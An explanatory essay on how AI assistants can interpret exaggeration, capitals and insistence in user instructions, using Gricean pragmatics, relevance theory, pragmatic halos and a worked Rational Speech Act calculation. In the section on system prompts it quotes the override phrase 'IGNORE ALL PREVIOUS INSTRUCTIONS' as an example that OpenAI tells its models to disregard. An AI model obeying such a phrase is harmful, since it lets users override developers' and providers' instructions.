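# Exaggeration and emphasis in user instructions as evidence of what users want

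## What can exaggeration and emphasis in an instruction tell an assistant?

People instruct AI assistants in ordinary language, which includes exaggeration and emphasis. They ask for a reply in "two words" when ten would do, forbid something "ever, under any circumstances", type in capitals, and repeat themselves. Hyperbole conveys strength of feeling or importance by saying more than is literally true or wanted. Emphasis is broader and includes any marking that makes part of an instruction stand out, whether or not it overstates anything. Someone who hears such an instruction from a colleague can interpret it using tone of voice and usually some knowledge of how that colleague talks, but an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude often has little more than the typed words.

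Suppose a user pastes in a twelve-page council document on replacing the town's buses, asks for a summary, and adds, "ONE sentence. I mean it." The document recommends electric buses, and its last page warns that the cost figures are two years old. The recommendation fits easily in one sentence. What the user meant by the emphasis determines whether that sentence should also include the warning, and whether a short second sentence would annoy or please them.

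### The assistant on the receiving end

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an account of one of these models' rhetorical habits, explains that a model cannot retract a token once it has produced it. Developers turn a language model into an assistant through instruction-following training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes fine-tuning on texts laid out as conversations, in which the model produces only the assistant's part. In a further stage, people rank candidate replies, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. How a model responds to a word in capitals therefore depends largely on the text it trained on and the replies that raters liked.

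The user's message is rarely an assistant's only instruction. A business that builds a product on a model can give it standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which users typically never see. Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices* gives the example of a prompt that makes the model a coding assistant specialising in Python. OpenAI calls a business's instructions developer messages and keeps the word "system" for its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* notes that a developer's instructions can conflict with the user's. The company ranks its own rules above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. Emphasis does not change that order. OpenAI tells its models that neither "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" nor a warning that thousands will die should affect how they interpret a higher-ranking instruction. If the council's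 system prompt requires every summary to mention out-of-date figures, a user cannot remove that requirement by writing in capitals.

On matters that are the user's to decide, emphasis helps show how strict a demand is, partly because users have no better way to show it. The message format in the *Model Spec* has fields for a message's sender and content, but none for strictness. It does include a setting for maximum length in tokens, but only in system and developer messages. A user who wants a firm limit has to state it in words and use emphasis to show that it is firm.

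### Forms of emphasis

Users can exaggerate by overstating a quantity. The linguist Neal Norrick gives the example of a speaker who has "about five thousand books" to take back to a library, when the true number might be ten or twenty. An exaggerated quantity can also be too low. Norrick (2004), in *Hyperbole, extreme case formulation*, defines overstatement as a claim higher or lower on some scale than the facts warrant. A user who asks for "one sentence" but would happily read three is overstating how short the summary has to be.

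Absolutes such as "always", "never", "all" and "none" express the end of a scale. Linguists call them extreme case formulations, a term from Pomerantz (1986). Intensifiers ("really", "absolutely", "extremely") strengthen a demand without changing its content. Users may also repeat the whole request or follow it with a tag like "I mean it", which adds insistence but no new content. Sometimes they state stakes, such as that their boss will fire them or a client is waiting. Stakes give a reason for the demand, true or not, while the other devices only make it more forceful.

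Writers used capitals to set text apart and show its importance well before anyone associated them with noise, according to The New Republic, which quotes a 1984 user of the Usenet discussion boards explaining that capitals meant yelling. Capitals can still mean either, and how much of the message they cover helps to show which. Heath (2018), in *Interpretations of Non-standard Capitalization on Twitter*, studied messages wholly or mostly in capitals and left out those with a single capitalised word, because these seemed to work differently, putting focus on the word as stress does in speech. In "ONE sentence", for example, the capitals contrast one with two or three, whereas in "one SENTENCE" they would contrast a sentence with, say, a bulleted list.

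### Why a listener looks past the words

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic explanation of why people look beyond the literal meaning of what others say. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people presume each speaker contributes what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point, which he called the cooperative principle. When someone's words seem not to fit the principle, the listener keeps the presumption and works out what the speaker must have in mind for the words to make sense. Hyperbole is one of Grice's examples. "Every nice girl loves a sailor" is so plainly untrue that the listener looks for something related that the speaker does believe. An assistant could instead read a request literally and take its words as an exact statement of what is acceptable.

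Grice framed his theory around exchanging information, and granted that it needed widening to cover directing what other people do. Instructions need the wider version because a command cannot be false. In the summary request, "one sentence" was already a complete order, so the added "I mean it" needs explaining. Grice discusses a similar case among statements, where a speaker who says without being asked that something is certain may raise a doubt about it, or may be hinting that others dispute it. In the same way, a user who adds "I mean it" seems to expect that the plain version would not be enough. Pomerantz found people using extreme wording in such circumstances, when they expected an unsympathetic hearing.

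The cooperative principle gives a reason to look for an explanation of a speaker's words, but Grice allowed that several explanations might fit and that the list of them might be open-ended. What the speaker implied would then be indeterminate too.

### What the emphasis may be evidence of

A user's preferences are about which possible replies they would rather have than others. The priority of a demand is how much it should count when it conflicts with another demand or with the quality of the result. A hard constraint is a requirement the user would not accept being broken, while a soft constraint is a preference the user would trade against other things. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a staff rota, where nobody can work two shifts at once but two consecutive days off would be nice. A constraint can have very high priority and still be soft, as long as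 some gain elsewhere would make up for breaking it.

The summary request may state an exact limit, for example because the summary has to fit in a one-line box on a meeting agenda. The assistant should then write one sentence and include the warning about old figures as a clause if it fits, because a second sentence would fail however useful it was. In Grice's everyday example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six.

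Or the user may mainly want brevity and be using "one sentence" as a rough measure of it. A sixty-word sentence would then follow the instruction literally but be too long, while two eight-word sentences would do very well. The user with the agenda box would reject the two sentences and put up with the sixty-word one if it fitted. Users are sometimes insistent without being exact. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects messages from students correcting ChatGPT, including one from a student who insists on the kind of change ("i mean keep the whole essay") but gives only a rough amount to cut ("around 300 words").

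A limit's scope is separate from its strictness. If the user next asks what the new buses would cost to run, the answer should be one sentence if the limit covers the whole conversation, but it can be as long as it needs to be if the limit covers only the summary. "ONE sentence" doesn't indicate which. Even "Always answer in one sentence" may not settle it, because an absolute is poor evidence that the speaker has considered the exceptions. For example, in one of Norrick's recorded conversations, a man says that his brother never calls, then immediately describes what happens when he does.

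Emphasis may also reflect the user's mood, though capitals are not a reliable sign of anger. Heath had 23 people rate tweets for happiness, sadness and anger on a scale of 0 to 100, showing each person either the original capitals or a version in standard type. On the ten tweets that readers found clearly happy, capitals raised the happiness rating from about 68 to 75. On the four clearly angry ones, the anger rating barely changed, from 68.8 to 69.3. Four tweets are too few to show that capitals never intensify anger, but the happy tweets show that capitals can accompany other emotions. When Heath (2021), in *NO NEED TO YELL*, had people read tweets aloud, capitals made their speech louder and higher in pitch, with longer syllables, a combination that suits a wide range of emotions. Exaggerated numbers also convey feeling. In the experiments behind *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words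 by Language Models* (2025), people inferred more feeling from an inflated price than from an accurate one.

If the emphasis expresses only the user's mood, the assistant should mostly change its manner. A harried user wants the summary without a cheerful preamble or an offer of further help, and may not care whether it runs to one sentence or two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its model's conduct, suggests that when a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. This treats the stated stakes as information about the person, in addition to anything they imply about the code.

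Emphasis is often a comment on the assistant's last reply. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found some friction in 49.7% of them. In nearly four-fifths of those, the user tried to recover from it. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Some follow-ups are ordinary further questions, so these figures do not isolate repeated demands. Restating a request is a clearer sign that the last reply fell short, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) classes it as negative feedback on that reply.

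An assistant should respond to a past failure by finding out what failed. If it has just written three paragraphs about buses, a user who replies "ONE sentence. I mean it" has made clear both that the answer was too long and how long it should be. Other repeated requests are much less helpful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a user who asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, disliked the result, and sent the same request again with only the word "Best" inserted. If the emphatic request opens the conversation, the failure behind it may have happened last week or with another company's product, where the assistant cannot see it.

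Finally, the wording may be a habit of speech. Some people write "I mean it" to everyone, and when they add it to a request for a one-sentence summary, the request is as flexible as it would be without it. Developers have similar habits. Anthropic advises them to soften phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" in their prompts, because prompts written for models that used their tools too little can make some newer models use them too much. The capitals in such a prompt reflect how an older model behaved, so they are a poor guide to how much the developer cares today.

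Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a user who needs text to fit a box on an agenda, and who got three paragraphs on the first attempt, has both a strict length limit and a reason to be frustrated.

### Wording as evidence

How far should the wording move an assistant towards one explanation or another? Probability theory has a standard answer in Bayes' rule. The prior is how probable each want was before the emphatic words came into it, for instance how many of the people who ask for short summaries need exactly one sentence. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given want would choose these words. Together they yield the posterior, the probability of each want once the words are known:

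P(want | words) = P(words | want) × P(want) / P(words)

Take 100 users, of whom 20 need exactly one sentence and 80 only want something short (the numbers are invented). If 60% of the first group would write "ONE sentence. I mean it", that makes 12 people. If 15% of the second group would write the same, that makes another 12. An assistant that receives those words should put the chance of an exact limit at one half, up from one fifth. But if both groups wrote that way equally often, the chance would stay at one fifth, however loud the capitals. Wording is informative only so far as people who want different things word their requests differently. (The Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener asks why a sensible speaker would have picked these words, builds on the same rule.)

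People word their requests somewhat differently depending on the stakes. Shao and colleagues used an AI classifier to score how precise and constrained users' language was, and found that the average score rose at every step from throwaway tasks to high-stakes ones, by 21% in all. Precision is different from emphasis, however, and with a rise of that size in the average, many users could still be fussy about low-stakes tasks or casual about high-stakes ones.

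When the evidence is this mixed, an assistant can err in either direction. It over-interprets emphatic wording when it gives the wording more force than the user meant, by treating it as exact, universal or overriding. With the bus document, it might write the sixty-word sentence, limit every later answer to one sentence, or drop the warning about old figures when the user would gladly have read a few more words to get it. It under-interprets the wording when it gives it less force than the user meant, by treating a real limit as mere emphasis. For example, it might write three good sentences for someone who has only a one-line box to fill.

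An assistant can misread a request in either direction even when the user emphasizes nothing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one takes the request too literally. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. OpenAI likewise asks its models to consider an instruction's intent and context along with its literal wording. Capitals and "I mean it" make a mistake more serious, because a user who insists will notice it, but they do little to show which mistake is more likely.

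An assistant can learn more from a reason than from emphasis. Anthropic's guide compares the bare instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with one explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them. The explanation is more effective, and the model can generalise from it, presumably to other marks the engine cannot pronounce. Similarly, a user who writes "One sentence, it has to fit on the agenda" uses no capitals but explains the limit, which leaves the assistant much less to guess.

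## How do people understand exaggeration?

Linguists and philosophers have developed their theories of exaggeration mostly from statements, such as a guest's claim that a hundred people came to a party. They disagree about how a hearer recognises an exaggeration and how much the hearer can still learn from the words after recognising it. Their theories lead to different advice about a request like "ONE sentence. I mean it".

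### Saying something openly false

Grice's cooperative principle includes a maxim that speakers should not say what they believe to be false. Unlike a liar, who hides the violation, someone who exaggerates breaks this maxim so openly that the hearer can rule out an attempt to mislead. Grice calls this flouting the maxim. The hearer assumes the speaker is still cooperating, and so looks for a related message that she does believe. *Truthfulness and Relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) gives the example of "You're a genius", which on Grice's approach conveys the weaker claim that the person is very clever.

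An assistant that treated instructions this way would take them literally unless the literal meaning was absurd. "Give me a million reasons to buy electric buses" is absurd, so the user presumably wants a long list. But a request for a one-sentence summary is sensible as written, so the assistant would write exactly one sentence.

Wilson and Sperber find two faults in Grice's account. First, if "You're a genius" conveys only that someone is very clever, the speaker could have said so more clearly in plain words, and another of Grice's maxims is to be clear. The second fault, which matters more for instructions, is that Grice's account requires the hearer to start from a blatant falsehood, yet people stretch words all the time without anyone noticing. A woman who ends a chat by saying "I must run to the bank before it closes" may only walk there briskly, and her friends will not register that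 she said anything untrue. A user who writes "one sentence" as a rough way of asking for something short may be stretching words in the same way.

### Looking for what matters

According to Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, hearers need not consider the literal meaning first. They treat the words as evidence of what the speaker means, try the interpretations that come to mind most easily, and stop at the first one that tells them enough to be worth the effort. *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors* applies this to an example in which Mary tells Peter that the soup is boiling. If Peter has just said that he is coming down to taste it, Mary is exaggerating and means that it is too hot to taste. If he is making the soup and must not let it boil, her warning is useful even if the soup is only nearly boiling. If he is waiting for it to boil so that he can skim it, her remark is useful only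 if the soup is actually boiling. Sperber and Wilson conclude that literal, loose and exaggerated uses shade into one another and that people understand all of them by the same process.

One of Wilson and Sperber's examples is in effect a request. Jane, who has a cold, is sitting in a cinema with Jack and says that she needs a Kleenex. Jack will offer whatever tissue he has, without considering whether she insists on that brand. But if she were angrily throwing away other brands, he would understand that she meant only Kleenex. Similarly, a user who asks for "one sentence" and mentions the one-line box on the agenda makes it clear that the limit is exact.

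The purpose of a limit also determines whether people can go over it or under it. Wilson and Sperber point out that people accept "The lecture starts at five o'clock" if it starts at five past, but feel misled if it started at five to. The reverse is true for the time a lecture ends. The same should apply to limits on length. A user who asks an assistant for "500 words" may be filling in a form that accepts no more than that, so 480 words would be fine but 520 would not. Another user may make the same request for an essay that must reach 500 words, in which case 480 would be too short.

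Relevance theory therefore works well when the hearer knows the speaker's purpose. Peter can interpret the remark about the soup because he knows what he was planning to do with it. An assistant that has only a council document and five emphatic words may not know whether there is an agenda box, and the theory has no default interpretation for such cases.

Some relevance theorists have since questioned part of the continuum. In *Metaphor and hyperbole*, Rubio-Fernández, Wearing and Carston (2015) compared the two figures in three experiments, in which people paraphrased sentences, read them at their own pace or verified them. They found significant differences, which they explain by proposing that hyperbole changes the amount of something the words already refer to, whereas metaphor changes the meaning in several respects at once. *Continuum or separation* notes that most studies of the two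 together have been theoretical, often relying on illustrative examples, and that research on real discourse is still limited. If the distinction holds, an exaggerated instruction shows more clearly than a metaphorical one which quality the user cares about. An assistant asked for a summary that "sings" has to guess the quality, but one asked for "ONE sentence" can at least tell that the request is about length.

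### Direction and distance

Other accounts build on this link between hyperbole and amounts. Carston and Wearing (2015), in *Hyperbolic language and its relation to metaphor and irony*, define hyperbole as openly overstating some property that comes in degrees in order to evaluate a situation. Nouwen, in *Meiosis and hyperbole as scalar phenomena*, gives a more formal definition that uses three points on a scale. Suppose a nervous host invited 60 people to a party, expected about 30, and got 58. When he asks whether it went well, a guest says, "There were a hundred people in your living room." The expected number is 30, the true number is 58 and the stated number is 100. In a hyperbole the three always come in that order:

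expected < true < stated

People can also exaggerate downward. If only 20 of the expected 30 people had come, "Nobody came" would exaggerate the shortfall, since the expected number is 30, the actual number is 20 and the stated number is 0. In both cases the statement is false, but the hearer still learns whether the truth lies above or below what was expected.

For an instruction, the middle point is what the user would be happy with. Suppose the assistant would normally summarise the bus document in eight sentences, and the user writes "ONE sentence" but would accept three. The length the user wants is then between the usual length and the stated one. If the user is not exaggerating, it is exactly one sentence. The assistant cannot tell whether the user is exaggerating, but it can be sure that the user wants something much shorter than usual. It should not go even shorter than the user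 asked and offer a three-word fragment. Nouwen gives temperature as a case where both extremes are bad, and the length of a summary is surely another.

The size of an exaggeration also indicates how strongly the speaker feels. "I've got millions of things to do today" expresses a stronger feeling than "I've got a hundred things to do today", though Nouwen does not suggest that the first speaker has more to do. Popa-Wyatt argues in *Hyperbolic Figures* that the point of hyperbole is emphasis, and that a wider gap between the words and what was expected conveys more surprise, excitement or frustration. So if a user first asks for "a couple of sentences" and then for "two words", the change may reflect growing irritation more than a tighter space limit.

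Nouwen also observes that an exaggeration entails its main message. If nobody came, then fewer people came than the host expected. Similarly, a one-sentence summary is short, so an assistant that takes an exaggerated limit literally will still give the user the brevity they wanted. Any harm will come from losing something else, such as the warning about old cost figures.

With understatement, by contrast, the hearer has to strengthen what was said. After a disaster someone may say "That could have gone better", which is true but much too weak. Similarly, a polite user who writes "this could be a little shorter" may want half the text gone, and an assistant that trims ten words would follow the instruction without giving the user what they wanted.

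The direction of an exaggeration is reliable only if the speaker is not being ironic. A guest could mockingly tell a nervous host, "Yes, what a disaster, nobody came", and mean the reverse. Nouwen's test is to add "... Not!" to the remark, which suits an ironic remark but ruins a sincere exaggeration. A user who has just received three paragraphs and replies "Great, make it even longer" could add "Not!" without changing the point, and an assistant that obeyed would lengthen a text the user wanted shortened.

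### Round numbers and the words that tighten them

People often give inexact numbers without exaggerating. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example of a speaker who says that five hundred people attended a rally, knowing that there were 489. Nobody would blame the speaker for rounding. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, treats such statements as false but close enough to the truth. He describes an expression as having a pragmatic halo, a set of alternatives that differ from its strict meaning only in ways people can ignore in the situation.

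The size of the halo depends on what people need the information for. Lasersohn imagines raiders waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough to the truth for them if a few insomniacs are awake at home, but not if the few who are awake are standing guard. Speakers also adjust how precise they are to suit the occasion. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, cite an experiment in which people rounded the time of a car accident more often when telling a neighbour than when making a statement to the police.

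Lasersohn calls words such as "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" slack regulators, because they limit how far the truth may be from what the speaker says. "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" allows less deviation from three o'clock than "Mary arrived at three o'clock", though on his account both are strictly true in the same circumstances. Emphasis may work in a similar way. A guest who says "A hundred people, I mean it" may mean the number literally. But the guest may also be insisting on the general point that the room was packed, so "I mean it" is a less reliable sign of exactness than "exactly".

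With numbers, "pragmatic halo" has come to mean the tendency to take round numbers as approximate and sharp numbers as exact. Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, attributes this tendency to speakers' preference for short expressions and familiar points on a scale. Someone who says "forty" may have chosen it for convenience when the true figure was 39 or 41, but speakers have no such reason to say "forty-one", so listeners take it as exact.

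On this view, a user who asks for "about 500 words" has said the number is approximate, so 470 or 530 should be fine. A user who asks for "487 words" probably has a reason for the exact number, such as the space left on a page, and may well object to 500. A request for "500 words" should usually be read as approximate, even without "about".

Katzir and Ariel's experiments cast doubt on that last prediction. In the first, 420 people read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl", saw the true number, and judged whether the speaker had given a reasonable description. Some participants read statements with only round numbers, and others read statements with only sharp ones such as 32. People were more forgiving of round numbers when the statement was off by three or seven, but about equally strict with both kinds when it was off by fourteen.

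A second experiment, with 236 people, tested how listeners interpret a speaker's numbers. Participants read a speaker's statement that there were 30 marbles, then judged whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33. Only 10% of responses accepted the range when the number had no modifier, compared with 86% after "about" and 6% after "exactly". These figures combine round and sharp numbers, which hardly differed. A practice round may have taught people to reject ranges, so Katzir and Ariel repeated the experiment without it, with 234 people and the looser wording "close to 30". Acceptance rose to 37% for numbers without a modifier and 21% after "exactly", but participants still showed no sign of interpreting round numbers more loosely than sharp ones. This is surprising because Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, found that people interpreted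 round prices less exactly than sharp ones.

Katzir and Ariel's explanation is that people know speakers round numbers but do not normally take this into account when they interpret one. An assistant that reads "500 words" would be like the participants who had to say what the speaker meant, so it should aim for 500. A user who receives 489 words would be more like those who compared a statement with the facts, and would probably forgive the difference more readily than if they had received 400. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only statements and the participants did not know why the marbles mattered to anyone.

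People seem to interpret other words more loosely than numbers. Katzir and Ariel report that in work by Ronderos and colleagues, people accepted small departures from the exact meanings of adjectives like "empty" and "straight" 68% of the time, even when the context favoured a strict reading. "Keep the tone perfectly neutral" therefore probably allows more deviation than "exactly 500 words", although "perfectly" and "exactly" are both slack regulators.

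### "Always", "never" and "everything"

People rarely use "always" and "never" to report a count, even though both words are exact when taken literally. Pomerantz described expressions like these in 1986 as extreme case formulations. People often use them to support a complaint, as when a passenger says that the bus is always late. They can also use them to put the blame on the thing itself ("everyone hates that route") or to make behaviour seem acceptable because it is common ("everybody parks there").

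The psychologist Derek Edwards later pointed out that a single exception refutes an extreme claim. Speakers often soften such claims when challenged, so that "never" becomes "hardly ever". Edwards argued that the extreme version shows how strongly the speaker feels, and that hearers often understand it that way instead of searching for exceptions. If a user writes "You always ignore my length limits", an assistant that points to the two occasions when it kept to them is taking the complaint more literally than the user meant it.

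"Everything" and "all" can also mislead when a speaker means them literally, but only within a group that the situation supplies. Someone who looks round an office and says "Everyone has gone home" means everyone who works there. Linguists call this quantifier domain restriction. If a user who dislikes a draft summary tells an assistant with access to their files, "Delete everything and start again", they almost certainly mean only the draft, and the assistant should not delete the council document that the draft summarises.

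Restriction and exaggeration both make the literal words too strong, but the assistant should respond to them differently. If "everything" is an exaggeration, the assistant may keep a good opening line. If it is restricted to the draft, the assistant should delete every word of the draft and nothing outside it. Slack regulators such as "all" and "absolutely" leave less room for exceptions, but they do not settle which things the speaker is talking about. "All the townspeople are asleep" rules out wakeful insomniacs in Lasersohn's town but does not cover the next town. Similarly, "delete absolutely everything" makes it less likely that the user wants to keep the opening line, but it is poor evidence that they want to delete the council document.

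### From statements to commands

These accounts apply less well when the exaggeration is in a command. The host in Nouwen's example was at his own party, so he can tell that the remark about a hundred people coming is false and roughly how many came. An assistant told to write one sentence is given the stated amount and can estimate what the user would normally expect, but it has to infer the amount the user would accept, which lies between the two and which only the user knows.

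A command also cannot be false, so the assistant cannot use falsehood to recognize that the user is exaggerating. It can easily obey "ONE sentence" or "never use bullet points" to the letter, so it has to rely on other signs of exaggeration. The command may be impossible to carry out, as with "never make a mistake again". It may also defeat the user's obvious purpose or clash with the rest of the request, as when someone wants one sentence that explains all nine of a report's recommendations and what each will cost.

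The absence of these signs makes a literal reading only a little more likely. The user with the agenda box and the user who dislikes long answers would both make requests that are possible, sensible and consistent. Grice's hearer, who takes words literally until something is plainly wrong, would take both requests literally and be mistaken about one of them.

Absolute words such as "never" change most when they move from statements to commands. A passenger who says the bus is never on time has to back down when it arrives on time, but if a user says "never use bullet points" and the assistant uses them once, the assistant has to explain itself. The user might have welcomed the exception, such as bullet points for a list of twenty bus stops, but doesn't need to think of it when giving the instruction.

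The linguists Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer propose that an imperative commits the speaker to a preference that guides the speaker's own choices. Their proposal has to cover wishes such as "Get well soon" and offers such as "Have a biscuit" as well as orders. On this account, an assistant can infer from the imperative "Write one sentence" that the user prefers one sentence, but not what the user would give up to get it.

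If commands express preferences, a user can exaggerate either what they want, by asking for one sentence when three would do, or how much they want it. The second is closer to ordinary hyperbole. "The length matters more than anything else" is a statement about the user's priorities, so it can be false, and it often plainly is, since hardly anyone would choose a short summary that recommends the wrong buses over a longer one that recommends the right ones. An assistant can recognise that kind of exaggeration much as the host recognises the remark about his party, and still take the length seriously.

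English verbs show some differences in how strong a requirement is. "You should mention the age of the figures, but you don't have to" makes sense, whereas "You must mention the age of the figures, but you don't have to" contradicts itself. So "should" suits a soft constraint, and "must" suits a hard one. But people also say "You must try this cake" to guests who are free to refuse, and a user who writes "It must be one sentence" may be exaggerating too.

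## How can an exaggerated demand be turned into probabilities about what the user wants?

The earlier calculation with 100 users relied on guesses about how often people who want different things would write "ONE sentence. I mean it". The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model can be used to calculate these frequencies by assuming that speakers choose their words for the effect on a listener.

### Reasoning about the speaker

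*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the basic model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word. She says "blue", and the listener has to work out which object she means.

The calculation starts from an imaginary literal listener, who knows what words mean but does not think about why anyone chose them. If m is a possible meaning, u is the utterance and P(m) is the prior, this listener's probabilities are:

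L0(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. "Blue" is true of two objects, so a literal listener with no other information gives each a probability of one half.

The speaker chooses her words by considering how likely this listener is to arrive at the right meaning:

S1(u | m) ∝ [L0(m | u) × e^(−C(u))]^α

C(u) is the penalty for an utterance, such as the effort of saying it, and α is how consistently she picks the best option. If α is 1 and C(u) is the same for every word, she uses each word in proportion to its chance of success. For the blue circle, "circle" always succeeds and "blue" succeeds half the time, so she says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each succeed half the time, so she says "blue" half the time.

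A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, using the speaker's choices as the likelihood:

L1(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S1(u | m)

With equal priors, the weights of one half and one third become 60% for the blue square and 40% for the blue circle. The listener favours the square because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". But if the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the square to begin with, it remains the better guess.

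The same reasoning applies to a user who asks for "a short summary". Someone who needed exactly one sentence could have written that, so the vaguer request is evidence against an exact limit.

### Why the basic model misses exaggeration

The pragmatic listener in this example rules out the green square because "blue" is false of it. The basic model has the same difficulty with exaggerated limits. Suppose a user asks for one sentence but would be happy with three. A literal listener who reads "one sentence" gives three sentences a probability of zero, so in the model a speaker who wants three sentences never sends that message. The pragmatic listener then multiplies the prior probability of three sentences by zero. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that this happens with every meaning that the literal words exclude. An assistant that used the basic model would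 be certain that the user wanted exactly one sentence, even if hardly anyone ever does.

Kao and colleagues solved the problem with two changes, which they developed for remarks about prices. In their model a meaning has two parts, the actual price s and the speaker's attitude a, which is whether she thinks the price too high. The literal listener takes the price from the words and guesses the attitude from the price:

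L0(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s = u, and 0 otherwise

A buyer who really paid 10,000 dollars for a kettle would almost certainly think it was too expensive. So a literal listener who hears "The kettle cost 10,000 dollars" gets the price wrong but correctly infers how the buyer feels about it.

That is still not enough, because a speaker who cares about conveying the price would avoid a false one. The other change therefore gives the speaker a goal, g, which may be to convey the price, her attitude or both. She judges her words only by whether the listener gets that part right:

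S1(u | s, a, g) ∝ L0(the part of (s, a) that g concerns | u) × e^(−C(u))

If she only wants to convey that the kettle was too expensive, "10,000 dollars" works very well whatever she paid. The pragmatic listener does not know her goal, and so adds up the possibilities:

L1(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × S1(u | s, a, g), summing over the goals g

Such a listener finds it very unlikely that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars, but quite likely that an annoyed buyer would say it did. The best explanation is that the kettle cost much less and the buyer thinks it was too expensive. The model also produces the pragmatic halo if speakers may want to convey only an approximate price and sharp numbers take more effort to say.

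### How well the model predicts people's judgments

Kao and colleagues tested the model on electric kettles, watches and laptops. To measure the priors, they had 30 people rate how likely each item was to cost various amounts, and another 30 rate how likely a buyer was to find each price too high. A further 120 people then read scenes in which a friend asks whether an item was expensive and the buyer answers with a price, from about 50 to about 10,000 dollars. These readers rated how likely it was that the item had really cost each of ten amounts.

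The model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at r = 0.968, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers fitted two parameters to the data, one for the extra penalty on sharp numbers and one for people's reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale. A wide range of penalties fit almost as well, so the result does not depend much on the exact penalty chosen.

In another experiment, 160 people learned both the real price and the price the buyer stated, then rated how likely the buyer was to think the item too expensive. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at r = 0.775. No model could have done much better, because the ratings were fairly noisy, with those from one half of the participants correlating at only 0.833 with those from the other half.

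Removing parts of the model shows what each contributes. Without uncertainty about the speaker's goal, the model interpreted "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" entirely literally, even though it still included the information about attitudes. When the only possible goals were to convey an exact or an approximate price, the interpretation could include 1,001 dollars but no price below 1,000. People interpreted "1,000 dollars" as an exaggeration more readily for a kettle than for a laptop, and the model did not reproduce this difference when the measured price priors were replaced with equal probabilities. When every price was made equally likely to annoy the buyer, the model did not reproduce the extra annoyance that people infer from exaggeration.

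Two sets of numbers can be correlated, meaning they rise and fall together, without being equal. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues later calculated that the model's probabilities differed from people's by 4.4 percentage points on average, which is a noticeable error because the average probability across ten possible prices is only 10%.

Prices also suit this model unusually well, because most people know roughly what a kettle costs and the friend's question had already made the buyer's opinion relevant. A user who asks for a summary, by contrast, has not been talking about how much length matters to them.

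### "One sentence" as a worked example

Kao and colleagues say that other attitudes could replace annoyance in their equations. For an instruction, that attitude could be priority. The example below uses priority and invented numbers to illustrate how the equations work. It is not a finding of Kao and colleagues, whose experiments involved no instructions.

Suppose that users who want a summary of the bus document would be happy with 1, 3 or 10 sentences, with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Brevity is a high priority for 90% of those who want one sentence, 60% of those who want three and 10% of those who want ten. Before reading any limit, an assistant should therefore put the chance that brevity is a high priority at 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.1, which is 36.5%.

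The user can write "one sentence", "three sentences" or "ten sentences". All three take the same effort to write, α is 1, and the user is equally likely to be conveying the length or the priority.

A user who wants to convey length always states the length they would accept. A user who wants to convey high priority chooses each message in proportion to how likely a literal listener would think high priority is after reading it. That listener would put the chance of high priority at 0.9 after "one sentence", 0.6 after "three sentences" and 0.1 after "ten sentences". These add up to 1.6, so the user writes "one sentence" with probability 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56, whatever length they would accept. For a user who wants to convey low priority, the figures are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so the probability of writing "one sentence" is 0.1 / 1.4, or about 0.07.

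The assistant doesn't know which goal the user has, so it averages the probabilities under the two goals. A user who wants one sentence and gives brevity high priority writes "one sentence" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5625, or 0.781. If the user gives brevity the same priority but would accept three sentences, the length goal contributes nothing and the probability is 0.281.

| Length wanted | Priority of brevity | Prior | Chance of writing "one sentence" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
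|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0.045 | 0.781 | 0.0352 | 0.234 |
| 1 | low | 0.005 | 0.536 | 0.0027 | 0.018 |
| 3 | high | 0.270 | 0.281 | 0.0759 | 0.505 |
| 3 | low | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.0064 | 0.043 |
| 10 | high | 0.050 | 0.281 | 0.0141 | 0.094 |
| 10 | low | 0.450 | 0.036 | 0.0161 | 0.107 |

Dividing each entry in the fifth column by the column's total, 0.150, gives the posterior. After the user asks for "one sentence", the probabilities of the three lengths are about 25%, 55% and 20%, and the probability that brevity is a high priority rises from 36.5% to 83%.

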